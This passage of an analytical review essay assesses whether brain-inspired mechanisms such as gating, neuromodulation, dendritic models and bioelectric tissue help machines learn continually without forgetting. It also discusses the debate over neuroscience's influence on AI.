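The network of Masse and colleagues needs someone to identify the task even at test time, which conflicts with task-agnostic learning. They say their method can't recognise a context or compare it with earlier ones. It probably doesn't help with transfer either, because it selects units at random and so can't ensure that related tasks share useful ones. Zenke and Laborieux add that it isn't clear whether brains use a similar principle.

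In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, a network trained on two alternating tasks learned to use different units for each. When the researchers set up such a division by hand, the network could also learn the tasks one after the other without forgetting the first. But it still received a signal that identified the task.

Other models in the article infer the context. A 2020 system by Tsuda and colleagues, modelled on how the prefrontal cortex switches between strategies, detects a change of context from its own errors. If a network that is usually right suddenly starts making mistakes, the situation has probably changed, and the network should try other units. The system transferred knowledge better and used less memory. Another model infers the context from recent inputs.

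Both approaches need more than a single example. A machine can detect a change from its errors only if it finds out that its answers were wrong, and it can use recent inputs only if the context lasts for a while. A robot at work will often have both kinds of information, but a network in a class-incremental test may have to classify one photograph without any feedback, and then it has neither.

### Gating parts of a neuron

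Masse and colleagues based their method on evidence that the brain gates individual dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. In 2015 Cichon and Gan found that different movement tasks strengthened synapses on different branches, according to *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing*. The artificial version is cruder because it switches off whole units.

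A study by Onasch and colleagues, published in *Neuron* in August 2026, models the dendritic branches themselves. *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from SyNergy, the Munich research cluster of one of the researchers, describes the model. Each simulated neuron has several branches, and inhibitory neurons determine which branches can learn in a given context. A neuron can therefore belong to several overlapping groups, each representing a different memory, and use a different branch for each. Learning a new memory doesn't change the connections on the other branches. In one test, the model used sounds to tell apart visual signals that were ambiguous on their own.

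The model still depends on a context signal. Miehl (2025), one of the researchers, wrote that an earlier version assumes groups of inhibitory neurons already represent the context. Experiments have not yet confirmed the mechanism either, as The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) notes.

Experiments on mice show that inhibition affects the balance between stability and plasticity. *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Marcos, 2026) reports that less inhibition during learning helped mice tell similar experiences apart later but made their memories more prone to interference. More inhibition made memories stable but harder to distinguish. The experiments changed inhibition across the dentate gyrus, so they don't test whether the brain protects memories branch by branch.

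### Controlling how much to learn

Some neurons release chemicals, called neuromodulators, that affect activity and learning across large parts of the brain. Kudithipudi and colleagues discuss four of them. Acetylcholine shifts attention between what stands out and what matters for the current goal, and it responds to expected uncertainty, as when an animal knows that a cue is unreliable. Noradrenaline responds to surprise, as when a reliable cue suddenly fails. Serotonin affects patience and assertiveness, and its level seems related to how an animal assesses risk. Dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it received. It can also help make a temporary change in a synapse last, in some cases only if the synapse was recently active.

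Many models express this as a product:

Δw = η · M · e

Here Δw is the change in a weight, η is the learning rate, e is the change determined by the synapse's recent activity, and M is the modulating signal. Suppose η is 0.1, e is 1, and M works like dopamine. If an animal expects a reward of 0.8 and receives 1, M is 0.2 and the weight rises by 0.02. If it receives nothing, M is −0.8 and the weight falls by 0.08. If the reward is exactly as expected, M is 0 and the weight stays the same. A synapse that wasn't recently active has an e of 0, so its weight doesn't change, whatever the reward.

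Replacing e with −∂L/∂w gives the ordinary training rule given at the start, with a learning rate that M can raise or lower. Neuromodulation differs from gating because a unit with M at 0 can still contribute to the network's answer while its weights stay fixed, whereas a gated-off unit neither contributes nor learns. A machine can therefore use an old skill without changing it. In the brain the two mechanisms overlap, since neuromodulators also affect which neurons are active. The dendrite model falls between them because its inhibition controls where learning happens.

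A single value of M for the whole network can't protect old knowledge very well, because it slows the learning of every weight by the same proportion. Laborieux and colleagues came close to testing this when they cut the learning rate after each task, which preserved much less old knowledge than making each weight harder to change individually.

One remedy is to let M vary across the network. In 2017 Roby Velez and Jeff Clune, a co-author of the 2022 article, tested this on a small network that had to learn which foods were safe in summer and which in winter. A simulated chemical spread from fixed points and changed how fast nearby connections learned. The network learned each season in a different group of connections, which eliminated catastrophic forgetting. However, the task was very simple and involved only two seasons, compared with 100 tasks in the gating experiment.

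Another is to change M when the machine meets something new. Kudithipudi and colleagues describe simulations and robot memory tasks in which a novelty signal determines whether an experience starts a new schema, a framework of related memories, or joins an existing one. In work by Andrew Brna, who co-wrote the article, and colleagues, an uncertainty signal regulates the balance between stability and plasticity as the system stores memories. But a faulty sensor may keep producing surprises that contain nothing worth learning, so the machine needs to distinguish noise it should expect from a real change. The brain may use acetylcholine and noradrenaline to make a similar distinction.

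*Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) applies neuromodulation to recall instead, using gates to control which units of a network take part in retrieving stored patterns. The gates respond to the network's own activity during recall, so nobody has to identify the context. This improved retrieval, but Masse and colleagues were dealing with a different problem, the loss of old skills during training on new ones.

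## How well the step from biology to machines holds up

Kudithipudi and colleagues' case for copying biology rests on four premises, though they don't set it out step by step. The premises are that animals learn throughout their lives, that the nine mechanisms help explain how, that artificial versions of those mechanisms do the same job in machines, and that combining them will bring machines closer to lifelong learning. The evidence is strong for the first premise and gets weaker with each one after it.

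### From what animals do to how they do it

Some animals keep what they have learned even when their bodies change drastically. The article cites a 2008 study in which moths remembered something they had learned as caterpillars. Animals also learn on very little energy. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) note in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. But animals forget, so an engineer who copies an animal's memory should expect a machine that loses some of what it learns. Kudithipudi and colleagues name active forgetting as a process that could inspire future algorithms.

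It is hard to say which mechanisms let animals keep learning throughout their lives. The article's biology table uses dots to mark links, but they don't show how strong the evidence is for each one. Replay, for example, clearly helps form memories, but there is much less evidence that it prevents catastrophic forgetting in brains. Blocking a mechanism in an experiment can show that an animal needs it, but the same mechanism may do nothing for a machine that lacks the animal's other mechanisms.

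Kudithipudi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In their machine table, coloured hatching marks links that biologists suspect but nobody has built. In their conclusion, they describe many of the results as "small-scale demonstrations of individual features".

### Bodies, tissues and senses

Replay, metaplasticity, neurogenesis, gating and neuromodulation have fairly direct counterparts in neural networks. The article's other four mechanisms are further from machine learning, so they are a harder test of whether ideas from biology work in machines.

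Hierarchical distributed control carries over best. In animals, circuits called central pattern generators produce the rhythm of walking by themselves and respond to a stumble, while higher levels plan, select and adjust movements. Each level handles only a few signals, so it has less to learn, and one level can learn without disturbing the others. Robots benefit from a similar division. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite work in which robots learned faster by choosing among ready-made movements, called movement primitives.

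Engineers may not have needed biology to think of using layers. The article describes layers as typical of good systems engineering and gives network protocols as an example. One of the works in its table on machines is a mathematical theory of how to divide communication networks into layers.

Multisensory integration also works in machines, though much of it involves no learning. Birds are believed to combine balance signals from the head and the hips, and a physical model built by Darío Urbina-Meléndez, a co-author of the article, and colleagues suggests that the hip sense helps them perch. Combining signals helps because it reduces random error. If two sensors measure a robot's tilt with independent random errors of equal variance, averaging their readings halves the variance. The robot then tolerates noise better from the start, without learning from experience.

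A 2021 network by Tan and colleagues comes closer to learning. It learned colours by sight and associated the word "apple" with the fruit. It could then form an image of a blue apple from spoken words, though it had never been shown one. This is a small example of compositionality, the reuse of parts of old knowledge in a new combination. The experiment doesn't test whether the network keeps old skills while learning new ones.

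The step from biology to machines is larger for cognition outside the brain. Cells that aren't neurons also use pumps and ion channels to maintain a voltage across their membranes, and they exchange charged particles with their neighbours through gap junctions. These electrical networks help control how a body grows and regenerates. In 2019 Santosh Manicka and Michael Levin, who also co-wrote the 2022 article, built a computer model of such a tissue. In the model, each cell's voltage affects its channels and junctions, which affect the voltage of the cells around it, so a signal at the input cells can spread through the tissue and change the output.

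Manicka and Levin trained the model to work as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A single artificial unit can do the same by adding its inputs and switching on when the total exceeds 1.5. The model was meant to show that tissue without neurons could compute, and Kudithipudi and colleagues call it a proof of principle. It provides little evidence about lifelong learning, because an AND gate is one task with four possible input combinations, and a system has to learn at least two tasks before anyone can measure forgetting or transfer. The article also describes, only as a possible future application, a machine with an artificial brain and a bioelectric body that would keep adapting after losing the brain.

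The reconfigurable organisms in the article are alive. Researchers take skin cells from a frog embryo and let them recombine into small bodies that swim by beating tiny hairs called cilia. An injured body closes its wound within minutes and works as before, and groups of these bodies gather loose debris into piles. Kudithipudi and colleagues present this as evidence of noise tolerance and of the ability to exploit task similarity.

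Repairing a body isn't learning in the sense that most of the six features require. The article opens by describing learning as a process in which experience changes behaviour and improves performance, whereas a healed body has returned to its earlier performance. It would be learning if the body healed a second wound faster because of the first, or kept a new way of swimming after the repair. Repair resembles noise tolerance, since the body keeps working despite a disturbance, but it gives no evidence about forgetting or reusing skills.

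Flatworms come closer, because their tissue can store a lasting trace of a past event. After a brief change to their bioelectric circuits, some regenerate with two heads and go on producing two-headed worms, although their genes are normal. However, the experimenters imposed the change, and it didn't make the worms better at anything. (The article cites a 1991 paper on liver biopsies for the flatworm's ability to regrow from fragments. The ability is well established, so this is evidently a mistake in the reference list.) Tadpoles with an eye on the tail do learn from what they see, but they learn with their brains.

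The machine table is also misleading here, because the works it lists for reconfigurable organisms are studies of the frog cells themselves. The article suggests that engineers could extract the cells' signalling networks and use them in learning algorithms, which would be the step from biology to machines. A 2019 paper by Sam Kriegman, another co-author of the article, and colleagues is closer to a machine version. It describes damaged robots that recover by changing shape, but the table leaves it out.

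### Which models count as biological

The choice of models affects how successful biology appears as a source of methods. In the introduction, Kudithipudi and colleagues say they will leave out methods not directly inspired by a biological mechanism. They divide these into three groups: rehearsal methods, which retrain on stored or generated examples; architectural methods, which expand the network; and regularization methods.

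The article later presents methods of the kinds it excluded under biological names. Experience replay, which retrains a network on stored data, appears under episodic replay. EWC and SI, regularization methods that estimate how important each weight is and penalise changes to it, appear under metaplasticity. Memory Aware Synapses does this too, but it is on the excluded list. Variational continual learning is on both the excluded list and the list of biological methods.

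EWC's success doesn't show that biology was useful, because an engineer who had never heard of synapses could have derived its penalty from ordinary statistics. There is still a case for counting EWC and SI as biological, since their inventors compared them with the strengthening of synapses.

Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, has the same problem. The article says that dopamine inspired its algorithms and cites a 2015 paper on deep reinforcement learning, but later cites the same paper as an example of work it leaves out for being "less clearly biologically inspired". Some of the influence also ran from machine learning to neuroscience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed learning from errors in predicted reward by the 1980s, and in 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague used the idea to explain recordings from dopamine neurons.

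The rule also excludes competing methods. In the class-incremental comparison on photographs, brain-inspired replay scored well below the method that learns a separate generative model for each class. Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias, who co-wrote the article, had helped develop that method, but the article mentions it only in the introduction, among the excluded architectural methods. Readers therefore can't tell from the machine table whether biologically inspired models are better than the alternatives.

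Of the 61 works listed in the caption of the machine table, 32 share at least one author with the article, which has 43 authors. This overlap is partly to be expected when so many specialists write a review together, but it makes the table a poor guide to how widely other researchers had found these ideas useful.

### Combining the mechanisms

Kudithipudi and colleagues conclude that engineers should build systems that combine several mechanisms. Some combinations do help. Adding gating to synaptic intelligence (SI), for instance, raised accuracy on a long series of tasks. But those two mechanisms compensate for each other's weaknesses, so the result doesn't show that adding more mechanisms would also help.

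*Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) describes a more ambitious test, in which a system called GOLLUM controls a robot with six legs and 18 motors. Each skill has its own ring of units, a form of central pattern generator, which steps through four actions, two for swinging the legs and two for standing on them. GOLLUM predicts its sensor readings and reward. When those predictions fail, it treats the conditions as new and adds another ring, a step that Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong call neurogenesis.

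GOLLUM protects old skills by keeping them in separate rings, much as a separate network for each task would. It improves on that crude solution because the robot doesn't need to be told that conditions have changed, and a second layer of learning lets a new skill draw on old ones. The physical robot learned several skills within an hour, including walking, climbing slopes and bouncing. These are only a few related movements, though, and a robot that needed hundreds of skills would need many more rings.

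Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite the 2022 article, along with other reviews, for the four problems they set out to solve: forgetting, slow learning, failure to reuse knowledge, and networks that people can't understand. The first three overlap with the article's six features, but none of the six covers whether people can understand the network. The article seems to have influenced how they described the problems more than how they solved them.

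A composite model for image recognition made a smaller difference. In *Dynamic nested hierarchies*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) combined three processes that they compare with events in the brain. Their network adds a module when its errors stay high, removes modules that contribute little, and updates a module more often when its input is surprising. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, it scored 71.6%, compared with 65.1% for a network with no protection against forgetting. PackNet, which reserves some of a fixed network's weights for each task, scored 69.2%. DER++, a form of dark experience replay that stored 5,000 examples, scored 70.3%.

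The combination scored 6.5 points higher than a network with no protection, but only 1.3 points higher than a method that relies mainly on stored examples. It also grew from 86.0 to 93.1 million weights, while the other three networks stayed the same size. The result is useful where storing images is impossible, but the gain is modest for a combination of three mechanisms. The comparison with biology is also loose, because the model adds and removes whole modules, whereas a brain changes individual neurons and synapses.

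### Better tests and different chips

The article also calls for realistic test environments that go beyond prepared datasets. Its own survey shows the need for them, since the panel that sorts models by type of test lists 24 works under image recognition and only six under robotics. GOLLUM is the kind of test the article asked for, because a physical robot has to cope with slopes and imperfect sensors. Four years after the article, Jafari and colleagues still used split image sets, which make it easy to compare methods but have the experimenter decide in advance where each task begins and ends.

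The last main recommendation is neuromorphic hardware, or chips modelled on neurons. Most AI systems run on chips that multiply every input by every weight. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that takes a million multiplications, even if most of the inputs are zero. In a spiking chip, a unit sends a signal only when it becomes active. If 2% of the inputs are active, the chip processes only 20,000 connections.

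Chiel and colleagues say that many neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, can learn during use because their connections can change. *Design principles for lifelong learning AI accelerators*, published in *Nature Electronics* in 2023 with Kudithipudi as first author, took up the article's hardware recommendation directly, though design principles are an early stage of that work. Accelerators are chips built to run neural networks quickly. In 2026 Chiel and colleagues were still arguing that industry had made too little use of neurobiology to save energy. Using less energy would help meet the article's requirement of resource efficiency, but it wouldn't stop a network from forgetting. A network that overwrites its weights on an ordinary chip will also overwrite them on a neuromorphic one if the learning rule is the same.

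### How AI systems take in new knowledge

The most widely used AI systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid the problem of lifelong learning. Developers train a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, and usually stop changing its weights before people use it. Jafari and colleagues compare such models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

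A model can still use new information in its context, the text it processes while answering. The user may supply this information, or software may fetch it from the web, a collection of documents or notes the model saved earlier. To change the weights, developers usually train the model further and release a new version.

This arrangement provides several of the six features without lifelong learning inside the network. Old skills survive because the weights don't change. The model can often adapt to a new job from instructions or a few examples, and nobody has to tell it that the task has changed. The arrangement is weaker on resource use, because saved notes accumulate and the model must process them again each time it uses them. It is also weaker on skills that take long practice, because they are hard to write down.

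Some of the techniques involved resemble mechanisms in the article. Developers often mix older material into further training, which resembles replay, and many large models activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, which resembles gating. But mixing old and new examples is the obvious remedy for forgetting, even without any knowledge of the hippocampus, and activating only part of a large model mainly saves computation. The similarities are therefore weak evidence that the article's mechanisms contributed to these techniques. Those mechanisms contributed even less to saved notes and document searches.

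Some researchers still want the network itself to keep learning. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The algorithm regularly resets a few little-used units so that they can learn again. This somewhat resembles neurogenesis in a network of fixed size, but the article does not survey the algorithm. Continual backprop was designed mainly for networks that gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, so the claim about forgetting needs separate evidence. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a stake in the claim.

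### The dispute over brain-inspired AI

The success of language models has strengthened a wider criticism of basing machine learning on biology. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte writes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work. Duarte's analysis of citations found a real and growing but narrow connection between the fields, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. Most of the biology in the 2022 article is more recent and more detailed than those concepts.

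The main example is the transformer, the network design behind large language models. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that transformers lack internal dynamics and can't tell time, which makes them very unlike brains. Daniel Yamins, who works on both brains and AI, argued in an article from Stanford that artificial systems can work well without directly modelling biological intelligence. Sam Gershman, a psychologist quoted in Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI*, goes further, arguing that the strongest constraints on algorithms will always come from the problems engineers have to solve.

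In defence of brain-inspired AI, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* that neuroscience had long driven progress in AI and that faster progress required investment in basic research in both fields. Tolias and Terrence Sejnowski co-wrote both that paper and *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) reports a more modest defence from computational neuroscientists, who accept that AI and the brain have diverged but think researchers can still learn by comparing them.

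Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page respond to the kind of citation evidence that Duarte used. One argues that citations may miss the influence of people who carried ideas from one field to the other. David Sussillo, another signatory of the 2022 paper by Zador and colleagues, has had such a career, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs alongside an academic post at Stanford. In The Transmitter's interview *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), he discusses how the fields separated and where they might still meet. The magazine's caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term.

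According to the other commentary, many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. This reply is weaker because engineers and evolution can arrive at similar solutions independently. To show that biology helped, a researcher would need to trace how a finding about brains led to a design and show that the design performed better than the alternatives on the same test.

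Transformers, the critics' best example, show that a machine can become very capable without much help from recent neuroscience. But the weights of models built on them are usually fixed before release, so transformers are poor evidence about how to build a network that keeps learning, which is the problem the article addresses.
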